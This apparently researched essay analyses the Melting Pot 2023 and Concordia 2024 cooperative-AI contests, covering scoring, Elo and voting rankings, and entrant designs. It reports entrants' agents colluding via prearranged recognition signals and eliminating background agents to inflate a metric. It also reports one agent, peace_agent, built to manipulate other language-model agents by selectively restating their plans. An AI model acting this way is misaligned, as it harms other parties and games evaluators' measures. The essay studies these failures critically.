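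Melting Pot averaged the returns of all the focal agents, so entrants had no reason to sacrifice some agents for a leader. Otherwise, the winning agents in *Territory: Rooms* behaved much like those in 2004, recognising one another by a prearranged opening and attacking everyone else. They also had more opportunity to do this than in 2004, since in some scenarios eight of the nine players were copies from the same team.

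A ban on such signals would be hard to enforce. Slany and Kienreich argue that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding. They also describe a false alarm from a 2005 league that allowed only one program per team, where two low-scoring programs seemed to be helping the winner. The same two programs had helped Slany and Kienreich's own entry just as much, although it contained no collusion. A ban would make even less sense in Melting Pot, because coordination within a team's group of agents was part of what the organisers wanted to test.

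### What happened to the strangers

Trivedi and colleagues examined the top 12 submissions and found that teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low returns. The problem was particularly severe for agents that followed hand-written rules. In one video, two focal agents eliminate the only background agent and then share the territory. These results contradicted the Cooperative AI Foundation's statement to entrants, on its *Cooperative AI Contest* page, that agents "must engage in cooperative behaviour" to attain a high per-capita return.

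Trivedi and colleagues also describe a milder case from *Clean Up*. Focal agents lined up to recognise one another, started cleaning so that the reciprocating bots would join in, and then left the cleaning to the bots and ate apples for the rest of the game. They did not consider this necessarily antisocial, since the river stayed clean.

The top two teams owed their places to high scores in a few games and did very badly in others. Judging by the profiles that Trivedi and colleagues drew up for eight submissions, the winner was the weakest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a team near the bottom of the ranking was the best in *Allelopathic Harvest*. An entry's score in a game had no upper limit, so a very high score in one game could make up for a poor score in another.

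Trivedi and colleagues explained that they had not allowed for hand-written rules. They had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal and background agents. This explanation is incomplete, because people can target a loophole almost as directly by designing rewards as by writing rules. Teams that trained their agents also looked for ways to tell copies of their own agents from other agents, and Tess-v1 gave its agents a full point for eliminating another player in *Territory: Rooms*, more than for capturing a wall.

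Their second lesson was that ranking teams separately on each game would have stopped anyone from winning by doing well on only a few. They also wanted more varied scenarios. In the public set for *Territory: Rooms*, for example, the bots are aggressors in two of the four scenarios and do nothing in the other two, so a team that practised on them never met a peaceful neighbour with an income to lose. Unsurprisingly, rookie concluded that players in this game "should be extremely aggressive".

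The third lesson was to use several measures of social welfare. Trivedi and colleagues recommend checking whether focal agents reduce the average return of the background population, which could indicate how trained agents would affect people. This check would catch agents that take over a productive neighbour's walls, but it would miss the elimination of an idle bot, which has no income to lose. It would also count against agents that successfully defend themselves against an aggressor. The measure therefore needs scenarios in which the background agents are worth protecting.

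### Reusing a test and scoring the wrong thing

Trivedi and colleagues use "overfitting" for two problems that need different remedies. One is that entrants who repeatedly see their scores on the same hidden scenarios can make changes that help on those scenarios but nowhere else. Melting Pot entrants had this opportunity during the practice phase.

Evidence from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, suggests that this problem is usually mild. Kaggle entrants see their scores on one hidden set of data during a contest, and the organisers use another set for the final ranking. If entrants had adapted too closely to the first set, their scores would drop on the second. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019).

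Melting Pot's results fit this pattern. Eight teams beat the best baseline on the public scenarios, eight on the practice scenarios and eight on the full final set. This is only weak evidence that the leading agents' performance did not drop sharply with new bots, because the eight teams may not have been the same each time and the final scenarios resembled the public ones.

The more serious problem was that the score left out what happened to the strangers, and using hidden scenarios cannot correct that omission. If the organisers had hidden 5,000 scenarios instead of 51, they would have measured focal returns more precisely, but agents that profit by eliminating strangers would have kept their advantage.

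### Inferring abilities from the scores

*Beyond the high score*, the 2025 re-analysis by Tešić and colleagues, investigated which abilities lay behind the results. It used measurement layouts, statistical models that infer a system's abilities from its scores and what each task requires. For example, if an entry does well in most scenarios but poorly in those that call for reciprocity, then according to the model it probably lacks the ability to reciprocate.

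Tešić and colleagues fitted the model to each submission separately. They used the seven labels that went with lower scores: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, acting under time pressure, adapting as a visitor and treating newcomers well. Each submission has an ability *θⱼ* between 0 and 1 for each requirement *j*, and a "base chance" *ρ* for requirements that are absent. Its expected score in a scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a product of seven factors:

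expected score = *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ × … × *λ*₇

Here *λⱼ* equals *θⱼ* if the scenario requires ability *j* and *ρ* if it does not. Because the factors are multiplied, strength in one ability does not cancel out weakness in another.

The Bayesian model starts with every level of ability equally likely, then narrows the range to the values that best account for a submission's scores. Tešić and colleagues averaged these scores over blocks of five games and held back a fifth of the averages to test the model's predictions.

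The estimates for the winner's best submission include a base chance of 0.84, a reciprocity ability of 0.42 and a visitor ability of 0.97. A submission from Team 4 has a slightly lower estimated base chance (0.81), a higher reciprocity ability (0.82) and a lower visitor ability (0.51). Putting these estimates into the formula gives the following expected scores.

| What the scenario requires | Winner | Team 4 |
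|---|---|---|
| None of the seven abilities | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Only reciprocity | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Only adapting as a visitor | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The winner does better than other submissions when a scenario requires none of the seven abilities and when the winner's agents are visitors, but worse when a scenario requires reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues found that some lower-scoring submissions were better at reciprocity, following conventions and treating newcomers well. The submissions did not differ significantly in teaching, forgiveness or acting under time pressure.

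High-scoring submissions tended to have a higher base chance. One of the weaker submissions had a base chance of about 0.77, compared with 0.85 for one of the strongest. This difference compounds across seven factors, so in a scenario with none of the seven requirements, the expected score rises from 0.16 to 0.33. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability. They found the same pattern in several submissions that used learning, not only in those with hand-written rules.

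A high base chance may also simply reflect competence, since an agent that finds the shortest path to an apple will do well whether or not a scenario calls for cooperation. The winner's low reciprocity despite its competence is stronger evidence, but it could partly reflect a weakness in one game. The winner did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the model does not account for which game a scenario belongs to, a limitation that Tešić and colleagues acknowledge.

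An earlier layout in the contest report, which did include the four games, predicted scores better than a simple baseline but worse than XGBoost, a standard prediction method that does not yield a profile of abilities. Its average squared error on data not used to fit it was 0.025, compared with 0.042 for always guessing a submission's average score and 0.012 for XGBoost. In the 2025 analysis, several submissions remained hard to predict, and Tešić and colleagues drew profiles only where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in a submission's scores. They recommend that future contests label scenarios more carefully and test each ability more often.

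### The organisers' defence

Trivedi and colleagues argue that the contest was valuable partly because it exposed these faults and gave the organisers concrete examples of how metrics that sound reasonable can work poorly in some of Melting Pot's games. Two years earlier, Melting Pot's developers had proposed measuring the bots' returns, so the organisers could have anticipated the weakness. But the proposal did not show how far entrants would go to exploit it, or that several teams would independently give their agents ways to recognise one another.

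Others can check these conclusions because the winning team put its code online, and Tešić and colleagues released the data and code for their analysis. Less survives from Axelrod's tournaments, according to Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), who set out to reconstruct them. Only a report remains from the first tournament. The programs submitted to the second still exist, but the final code that ran it does not.

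Trivedi and colleagues said they might do more in future to discourage entries that optimise for a single number. They expected to apply what they had learned to the following year's Concordia contest, with many of the same organisers and agents built around language models.

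## How the Concordia contest tested language-model agents

Agents in the 2024 contest acted by writing in plain language what they would say or do. The contest was named after Concordia, an open-source library that DeepMind released in 2023 for simulating groups of people with language models. *The Concordia Contest*, the organisers' abstract for the NeurIPS session, predicted that personalised language-model agents would spread and argued that their willingness and ability to cooperate would soon be critically important.

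### The Game Master

Concordia works much like a tabletop role-playing game, in which players describe what their characters attempt and a storyteller decides what happens. In Concordia, a language model does the storyteller's job. This "Game Master" describes to each agent what its character sees and hears, turns the agent's reply into an event in the story, and computes the scores.

The organisers gave each character a life story, with memories, personality traits and a place in society. Teams designed their agents without knowing these details, which Smith and colleagues call a "veil of ignorance". The agents had to role-play people who need to cooperate in groups that include strangers, according to *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from CBMM, a research centre at MIT.

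Smith and colleagues reproduce parts of a negotiation over some bruised apples. An entrant's agent plays the seller, Maeve Parsnipvale, who is bargaining with a buyer called Linnea. The Game Master gives Maeve's agent a description of the situation, including what Linnea has just said. The agent stores this observation, retrieves related memories, and puts the relevant material into a prompt for the language model. The model then writes Maeve's reply, saying that the apples are still good to eat and would make a delicious pie. The Game Master adds the reply to the story and passes it on to Linnea. Maeve later asks for one and a half coins per apple, rejects one coin as too low, and proposes one and a quarter. The two eventually make a deal.

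Each environment had its own reward model, also based on a language model, which scored the agents on the outcome the Game Master produced. As a simplified example, suppose Maeve sells apples to Linnea for 1.25 coins each. Each apple cost Maeve 1 coin, and Linnea can resell it for 2. Maeve gains 0.25 coins per apple and Linnea gains 0.75. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything.

To compare results across scenarios, Smith and colleagues rescaled each agent's return *R* using the lowest and highest returns that were theoretically possible:

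scenario score = (*R* − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

If the price in the example could be anything from zero to two coins, Maeve's return would lie between −1 and 1. Her sale would score (0.25 + 1)/2, or about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for no deal. A score of 1 means that an agent did as well as possible, whereas in Melting Pot it meant that an agent had matched the best published baseline.

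In the real negotiation, Maeve said she had paid two coins for each apple. If that was true, every price she proposed was below her cost. She may have been bluffing, but the agent may also have lost track of its own interests. The organisers had told entrants that agents should find cooperative strategies while "minimizing irrational losses", so an agent that simply gave way would not be doing what they wanted.

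Polite behaviour did not guarantee a good result either. Smith and colleagues used a language model to summarise how agents behaved. The summary described another merchant, Ivy Mossheart, as having "strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent", but she failed to close her deal.

In Melting Pot, the game's code fixed the effect of every action. A Concordia agent could try something the designers had never listed, such as offering a discount on next week's apples, and the Game Master worked out the consequences. This freedom is closer to how people cooperate, but it makes the result depend on a language model that can misread a sentence or get a sum wrong. Smith and colleagues state that rerunning the contest requires access to only one language model, the one the entrants used, so the Game Master evidently relied on it too.

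### Five situations

The organisers built the contest on five substrates, which are worlds without the players. Before the contest began, they labelled each substrate with the abilities they thought it required, so the results could not influence the labels.

| Substrate | Situation | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants play a series of small games, with time to talk before each decision | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
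| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over several rounds | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
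| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

Reality Show uses the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other classic games. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but both do worst if neither does. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a less valuable hare alone, so a contestant should hunt the stag only if they trust the other to do the same. Contestants can make promises in the conversation before each decision, and their reputations carry over into later games.

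Pub Coordination involves milder disagreements, since everyone would rather go out with friends than alone. But pubs sometimes close unexpectedly, and players may have to pass on the news and persuade others to change their plans. In State Formation, elders from two villages must reach an agreement with each other, satisfy influential people at home, and then contribute to the common defence as agreed. An elder who promises too much to the other village may lose support in their own.

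Some of the labels describe abilities that an agent could use selfishly. Smith and colleagues define negotiation scenarios as ones where agents must get the best outcome for themselves by communicating with others. An agent can also use persuasion, which four of the five substrates require, to get a partner to accept either a fair deal or a bad one.

The labels for coordination, hidden information and social networks are listed only for Pub Coordination, so one could not tell from an agent's poor results there which of the three it had trouble with. The re-analysis of Melting Pot by Tešić and colleagues had the same problem. The organisers had announced that the contest would test promise-keeping, reciprocity and partner choice, but none of these has its own label.

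### One model for every team

Every team had to use Gemma 2, a Google language model, in a version with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Teams submitted only a scaffold, the program code around the model that supplies its memory, prompts and decision steps. Smith and colleagues write an agent's policy *π* as

*π* = LLM(*f*(*o*))

where *o* is what the agent observes, *f* is the scaffold and LLM is the language model. The scaffold turns the observation into a prompt, and the model turns the prompt into a reply. An agent could repeat this process several times before acting, for example by asking the model what the other merchant wants, then what price to offer, and finally what to say.

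Besides wording the prompt, a scaffold can store facts that the model would otherwise lose, do arithmetic, and rule out actions that break a logical constraint. One team combined a Python utility function that scored possible actions with the model's assessment of past agreements and changing relationships.

The organisers had every agent use the same model, Gemma 2, so that richer teams could not win by paying for a better one. They chose it after comparing it with models from the Llama and Mistral families, because it performed best for its cost. They also capped the number of times an agent could call the model at each step and the length of its prompts and replies. During the evaluation, agents could not use plug-ins or outside databases. These limits kept all the agents in what the rules call the same "weight category" and made the organisers' costs predictable.

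Using the same model for every team also makes the results easier to interpret. If one team had used a much larger model and won, nobody could have told whether its scaffold had helped. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) takes the same approach, using the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model for all agents so that its experiments are comparable.

The drawback is that the contest measured scaffolds around one small model from 2024. Entrants reported that agents often said one thing and did another, and struggled to infer others' intentions. Smith and colleagues attribute many failures, including distraction from the task and selfish decisions, partly to the underlying model. A team could therefore have a good idea about cooperation and lose because Gemma 2 could not carry it out. A scaffold that does well by repeating goals to a model that loses track of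 them may also add little to a model that keeps track of them unaided.

Cooperation can also change greatly with the choice of model. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports scores for groups that mixed two models in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 scored 100 out of 100 overall, while groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B scored 9. The experiment compared models, not scaffolds, but it suggests that the Concordia contest left a lot untested. The contest could not show whether the best scaffold for Gemma 2 would also be the best for another model, or how its agents would treat partners running on a different model.

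### Making cooperation pay

The organisers wanted "cooperation-eliciting" scenarios, in which an agent reaches its own goals only by finding and achieving mutual gains. They followed the economist Thomas Schelling, who reduced social problems with many participants to a choice between two options. For each substrate, they divided the possible strategies into cooperative ones, such as striking, and uncooperative ones, such as going to work.

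In an example with invented numbers, four workers each earn 1 coin a day if they work and nothing if they strike. If at least three strike, the boss raises wages, which is worth 4 coins to every worker over the following days. Each worker's earnings therefore depend on what the other three do.

| Other workers on strike | Earnings from striking | Earnings from working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
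| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

An agent that always works earns only 1 coin unless three others strike without it, and one that always strikes earns nothing when too few others join. An agent does best by finding out what the others are planning and persuading enough of them to act together, which is why the organisers gave this substrate the label "persuasion".

But the last row shows that once three others have committed to striking, an agent earns more by going to work and letting them strike on its behalf. Whether it can do so repeatedly depends on the other workers. The organisers' background agents followed familiar human patterns, including naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. Conditional cooperators may stop striking after someone takes advantage of them, while naive altruists would continue.

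The contest kept Melting Pot's resident and visitor modes, in which copies of the entrant's agent are the majority and the minority respectively. Smith and colleagues link these modes to the idea from evolutionary biology that a successful way of behaving should survive the arrival of a few individuals who behave differently. A cooperative group should resist uncooperative newcomers, remain stable among cooperative ones, and change its habits only for better ones. Visitors to a cooperative group should recognise and adopt its way of cooperating, even if they would have started with another.

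During development, entrants' agents met only background agents inclined to cooperate. For the final evaluation, the organisers added some uncooperative populations to test whether agents would notice when there was no opportunity for mutual gain and protect themselves. Without this test, an agent that trusted everybody could have looked like a skilled cooperator.

These populations are also exceptions to the rule that agents score well only through mutual gains. Smith and colleagues first write that the scenarios in both phases were guaranteed to be cooperation-eliciting and have cooperative partners, but later say that this was true of most combinations. A high score against an uncooperative population may show good judgement about whom to trust, but it does not show that an agent can bring about cooperation.

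### From daily submissions to cross-play

| Phase | Partners | Use of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The organisers' cooperative agents | Feedback and a provisional leaderboard |
| Evaluation | The organisers' held-out agents, some of them uncooperative | Selecting five finalists |
| Cross-play | The other finalists | Deciding the winner |

The development phase ran from 15 September to 15 November 2024, although the Cooperative AI Foundation had planned to end it on 31 October. Teams could submit one agent every 24 hours and received an automated score. Beginners could start from an online notebook that required little or no programming.

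The test was less stable than the rule about a single model suggests. Concordia's developers were still changing the software, which the Cooperative AI Foundation later said made the contest logistically and technically difficult to run. Entrants complained of errors in the tutorial and had trouble reproducing the online tests on their own computers. They also complained that the evaluation model changed partway through, which made new scores hard to compare with old ones, so a team whose score suddenly fell could not be sure that its own latest change had caused the drop.

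Final submissions were due on 19 November, and 25 teams entered. The organisers tested the submitted agents on 14 held-out scenarios, compared with 51 in Melting Pot. They created these scenarios by changing the time and place of the story, the number of players and the background agents. Because the five substrates stayed the same, the evaluation tested whether agents could handle familiar kinds of social problem, such as a strike or a negotiation, in new settings with new partners. Unlike Melting Pot, the contest had no practice phase on hidden scenarios.

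The five best entries then went on to cross-play, in which entrants' agents met one another. The organisers added a sixth agent, a baseline called the rational agent. Unlike the earlier phases, cross-play could test how a team's agent dealt with strategies that other teams had designed to win the same contest.

### How Elo ratings work

The organisers ranked agents by Elo rating, the system used in chess. Raw returns were hard to compare because the settings of each substrate varied at random. For example, a merchant with expensive apples and a reluctant buyer may bargain well and still earn less than a careless merchant with an easy sale.

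Elo ratings depend on which of two competitors does better, not on how much either earns. If one agent's rating is *d* points above another's, the chance that it does better in a comparison is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. Equal ratings give a chance of 50%. In the evaluation phase, the highest-rated entry had 1588 points and the rational agent had 1477, a difference of 111:

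*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−111/400)) ≈ 1 / 1.53 ≈ 0.65

The leading entry should therefore have done better than the baseline in about 65% of comparisons. The fourth-place entry had 1564 points, 24 fewer than the leader, so the leader should have done better than it in only about 53% of comparisons (1 / (1 + 10^(−24/400)) ≈ 0.53).

In the usual version of the system, a competitor's rating changes after each comparison by *K* × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *E* is the expected score, and *K* sets the size of the adjustments. An unexpected result changes the ratings more than an expected one. With *K* = 20, an agent that leads its opponent by 111 points gains about 7 points for a win and loses about 13 for a defeat.

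Because Elo ratings ignore the size of a win, an agent that narrowly beats a rival in six scenarios out of ten and does disastrously in the other four will have the higher rating, even if its average return is lower. A single rating also cannot represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo ratings are sensitive to noise when agents are closely matched, and they checked the ranking with several voting methods. A rating does not measure cooperation on an absolute scale, since every agent could become less cooperative without any change in the ratings.

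### What changed after Melting Pot

The winning team in 2023 wrote rules by hand for each game. Concordia made that approach harder, because each team had to submit a single agent for all five substrates and could not predict the exact words of a conversation. The 2023 winners could write rules for finding the shortest path to an apple, but no similar rule covers how a village elder should reassure a worried neighbour. A scaffold could still contain fixed rules, and teams had two months to learn how the five substrates worked.

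Trivedi and colleagues had suggested ranking teams on each game separately. Concordia's main ranking instead used Elo ratings, which partly serve the same purpose because a huge win in one substrate counts no more than a narrow one. The organisers also barred anyone from joining more than one team and disqualified entries that overlapped significantly. These rules would exclude a block of cooperating programs like the one Southampton entered in the 2004 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament.

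Agents still had a reason to recognise their own copies, because in resident mode most of the characters in a scenario ran on the same entrant's code. Two teams took this into account. Secret AIgent added clone detection to encourage identical agents to cooperate, and Sherlock looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. In Melting Pot, recognising copies had helped agents cooperate with one another at strangers' expense, though it is not antisocial in itself.

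The most important proposal from 2023 was to measure what happened to the other agents. Smith and colleagues move toward this in their general account of the method, which scores an agent by the proportion of all agents in a scenario that play cooperative strategies. This score would credit an agent for drawing others into cooperation and avoid the old problem of comparing one person's welfare with another's, but it would not measure how the participants divide the gains.

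The contest ranked agents only by their own returns, not by their partners' welfare, according to both the announcement and Smith and colleagues' description of the rules. The organisers argued that defection in these environments typically reduced both social welfare and the defector's own return, so an agent's return could serve as a measure of its cooperation. The same assumption had failed in Melting Pot, although Concordia's designers had tried harder to choose situations in which it would hold.

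Even in Haggling, the assumption is only partly true. Maeve and Linnea both gain from a deal, so an agent that never compromises does badly. But once they are willing to trade, the price only determines how they split a fixed total gain. In the example above, selling at 1.9 coins instead of 1.25 would raise Maeve's score from about 0.63 to 0.95 and leave Linnea with a gain of only 0.1. Maeve's higher score would therefore come entirely from harder bargaining.

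Competition between finalists could make this worse. If a rating compared Maeve's gain directly with Linnea's, selling at 1.25 coins would count as a defeat for Maeve and walking away as a draw, even though the sale leaves both merchants better off.

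## What the Concordia results show about the agents and the ranking

In the evaluation phase of the Concordia contest, the average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest return theoretically possible in a scenario, to 1, the highest. Smith and colleagues conclude that agents still had considerable room to improve. The agents averaged more than 0.5 in several of the 14 scenarios and nearly 0.9 in one, but did relatively poorly in most.

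In some scenarios, an entrant whose agents play both sides cannot average close to 1, so a score of 0.426 does not mean that the agents achieved 43% of the possible cooperation. In the simplified apple sale described earlier, Maeve pays 1 coin for an apple that is worth 2 coins to Linnea, and the price *p* can be anything from 0 to 2 coins. If they fail to agree, Maeve scores 0.5 and Linnea scores 0, for an average of 0.25. If they trade, Maeve scores *p*/2 and Linnea scores 1 − *p*/2, so even agents that never miss a deal average only 0.5, whatever the price.

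The published standard error of the mean, 0.005, is too small to include the uncertainty from testing agents on only 14 scenarios, given how much the scenarios differed. If the scenario averages had a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure), a different set of 14 would typically shift the mean by about 0.2/√14, or 0.05, which is ten times the published error.

### Which situations were hardest

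Smith and colleagues used a regression model to estimate how each of the organisers' ability labels changed an agent's expected score. Five labels each lowered the average agent's score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour, and coordination.

In Concordia, nearly all the labels for cooperative abilities were associated with lower scores, as expected if the scenarios tested those abilities. In Melting Pot, this was true of only seven of 13 labels. However, Concordia's published list assigns eight labels to only five substrates, so the effects of the labels are hard to separate from those of the games. Persuasion applies to every substrate except Haggling, so its estimated effect depends heavily on how Haggling compares with the other four. Convention following and coordination each apply to only one substrate. Five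 average scores cannot determine eight separate effects, so the estimates also depend on the model's assumptions.

A substrate may also be hard for reasons that have little to do with its labels. For example, State Formation requires an agent to keep track of several people and agreements, which would challenge a small language model even if everyone's interests aligned. The essay *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* similarly argues that, in experiments on cooperation, complex scenarios make it difficult to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Simple games avoid this problem, but their results are harder to apply to real situations.

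Smith and colleagues also estimated ability profiles with measurement layouts, the statistical method used in the re-analysis of Melting Pot. Persuasion was the main ability that distinguished the best entries from the baseline, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These profiles cover only agents whose scores the model predicted reasonably well. For some of the others, every model tested did worse than guessing the agent's average score.

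### How many entries beat the baseline

The Cooperative AI Foundation reported that 15 of the 25 submissions performed better than its highest baseline, but Smith and colleagues found that only five did significantly better than the "rational agent", the baseline in the published rankings. Both counts are correct because they measure different things.

The figure of 15 is the number of entries ranked above the rational agent baseline, which is 16th of 26 in the evaluation phase's Elo table with 1477 points. Some of those entries are barely ahead. The one in 15th place has 1480 points, and a three-point lead means it should do better than the baseline in 50.4% of comparisons. The two agents just below the baseline have 1476 points each.

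The figure of five comes from a regression that compared each agent's scores with the baseline's, adjusting for scenario difficulty. For five agents, the entire 95% range of plausible differences from the baseline was above zero. Most of the others did about as well as the baseline or significantly worse.

If none of the 25 entries had really differed from the baseline, we would expect fewer than one to pass this test, and luck would be unlikely to produce five. The evidence is too weak to say whether the other ten entries that ranked above the baseline were better than it. So after two months of development, a typical team had no clear advantage over a ready-made agent supplied by the organisers.

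### What the entrants built

The table gives each agent's place in the evaluation phase among 26 agents, including the baseline, and its main idea according to its designers.

| Agent | Place by Elo | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | Choose among several "expert" personalities to suit the opponents |
| fluffyagent | 2 | Build a model of the world and the other agents, then reason from it |
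| super_agent | 3 | Consider each person's state of mind and avoid risk |
| cgcal | 4 | Seek common ground without forgetting expected profit |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | Choose the action with the smallest expected loss |
| Negotiation and reputation agent | 14 | Combine bargaining techniques with a record of whom to trust |
| Secret AIgent | 20 | Detect copies and cooperate with them |
| Sherlock | 23 | Look for potential colluders and change strategy accordingly |
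| J7_se7en | 26 | Ask questions about emotions, social standing and risk before acting |

The overall winner was cgcal, which Taehun Cha designed alone. Before each action, it weighed its expected reward and the common ground between the agents. According to the announcement by Cha's laboratory, *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024*, this allowed it to earn a lot "while maintaining a cooperative stance". The contest scores support the claim about earnings, but they do not show whether cgcal's partners were also better off, because the rankings are based only on each agent's own returns.

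Avinaash Anand Kulandaivel's fluffyagent came second. It first used its limited observations to build a structured description of the situation and the other agents. It then prompted the language model to reason about this description as a "trusted advisor", using ideas from game theory without assuming that people are perfectly rational. Finally, it combined all this information to choose an action.

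Hyeonggeun Yun took third place with an agent based on loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. The agent gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the smallest expected loss. The organisers had told entrants to avoid irrational losses, and caution is useful when some partners are uncooperative. Caution was also part of super_agent, which came third in the evaluation phase, and of the entry in sixth place.

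Similar ideas sometimes led to very different results. Another entry with "loss aversion" in its name came 18th, one point below the baseline. Several teams built agents that used theory of mind, which means reasoning about what others believe and want. These agents included super_agent and an entry that came tenth. The contest compared complete agents, so it could not show whether an idea failed because it was poor or because the team implemented it badly. An experiment would have to add or remove one part of an agent at a time to separate the two.

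The negotiation and reputation agent had a scaffold with many parts. Its documentation, *Concordia Contest Neurips 2024* (2025), describes a component that retrieved the ten most relevant memories and another that summarised the last 24 hours. Others tracked each person's trustworthiness, checked for impostors, listed the available options and picked the best one. The design drew on Chris Voss's negotiation techniques and on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources. The agent still had only 20 more Elo points than the baseline, so it would be expected to come out ahead in 53% of comparisons.

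peace_agent's designers built it to manipulate opponents' reasoning by repeating their stated plans with selective changes. This exploited language models' heavy reliance on the text of the conversation so far. The designers described the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment". This was wrong about the scenarios, where agents could make mutual gains, but true of the prizes, since a team can move up a ranking only if another moves down. The rankings list no agent called peace_agent, so it is unclear how well the strategy worked.

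Secret AIgent and Sherlock, the two entries that tried to recognise copies or colluders, both finished below the baseline, although such recognition had helped the winners of Melting Pot. Secret AIgent also used evolutionary search, repeatedly varying its agent's personality traits and keeping the best versions. Other parts of the agent may have caused its low rank, so the result does not show that recognising copies was useless. Recognising copies might also be undesirable even when it works. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for cooperation among language-model agents, warns that agents that disregard others' interests may cooperate in ways that amount to collusion.

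Some agents also failed to do what their designers intended. Smith and colleagues used a language model to summarise each agent's intended strategy from its code and compare it with the agent's behaviour. The model also rated each agent from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness, empathy, aggressiveness and consistency. The ratings for fairness, empathy and consistency were often low, and agents with better ratings tended to earn higher returns. This is some evidence that cooperative behaviour increased returns. However, the language model may have rated agents more favourably because their deals succeeded, which would produce the same correlation.

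### What happened when the finalists met

MegaMind led the evaluation phase but ranked last by Elo among the six agents in cross-play, 26 points below the baseline. The winner, cgcal, had been fourth in the evaluation phase.

The ratings from the two phases can't be compared without adjustment, because they average 1500 in each phase and so an agent's rating depends on how strong the other agents are. The six finalists averaged 1556 in the evaluation phase. If their relative strengths had stayed the same, each would have lost about 56 points in cross-play.

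| Finalist | Evaluation Elo | Expected cross-play Elo | Actual cross-play Elo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 1564 | 1508 | 1561 | +53 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1521 | 1538 | +17 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1506 | 1533 | +27 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1510 | 1476 | −34 |
| Rational agent | 1477 | 1421 | 1459 | +38 |
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1532 | 1433 | −99 |

MegaMind's lead in the evaluation phase implied that it would do better than the baseline in about 65% of comparisons. Its rating in cross-play implied only 46%. Part of this drop could be noise, but MegaMind's first place had not been narrow. It had beaten all 25 other agents under a method that counts head-to-head majorities.

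The most obvious difference between the phases is the partners. MegaMind used its past observations to choose a ready-made personality that would "counter opponents". This strategy may have suited the organisers' background agents particularly well because they followed familiar human types. Rival entries had more complicated strategies and may have been harder to classify. This explanation is only a guess, since the change in MegaMind's rating does not show what caused it.

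Success with the organisers' agents was a poor guide to the order of the finalists. The correlation between their Elo ranks in the two phases was −0.14, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. A low correlation is not surprising, because the five entries had qualified with high ratings within 26 points of one another, so small changes could easily reorder them. Still, a different entry would have won if the organisers had stopped after the evaluation phase.

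### Ranking the agents by vote

Smith and colleagues also ranked the agents with methods from voting theory, treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents by how well they did. Copeland's method gives an agent a point for every rival it beats in a majority of votes and half a point for a tie. Ranked pairs accepts majority results in order, starting with the clearest, and ignores any that would create a cycle with those already accepted. Iterative maximal lotteries finds an agent, or a random choice among several agents, that no rival would be expected to beat. It ranks those agents first, removes them and repeats the process with the rest.

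In cross-play, these three methods all ranked the agents in the same order: cgcal, fluffyagent, the loss-aversion agent, MegaMind, super_agent and the rational agent. MegaMind was fourth, above the baseline, so its last place depends on the use of Elo.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose all pairs meet equally often, and MegaMind wins 55% of its comparisons with each of super_agent and the baseline, but only 20% with each of the top three. It wins 34% overall. If the baseline wins 45% of its comparisons with each of MegaMind and super_agent, and 35% with each of the top three, it wins 39% overall. Elo will tend to favour the baseline because it wins more often, while Copeland's method will favour MegaMind because it has majorities against two rivals and the baseline has none.

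The methods' rankings differ more for the evaluation phase. The last column below shows results from an experimental method that treats every run of a scenario as a separate election. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= |
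| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= |
| Rational agent | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= |

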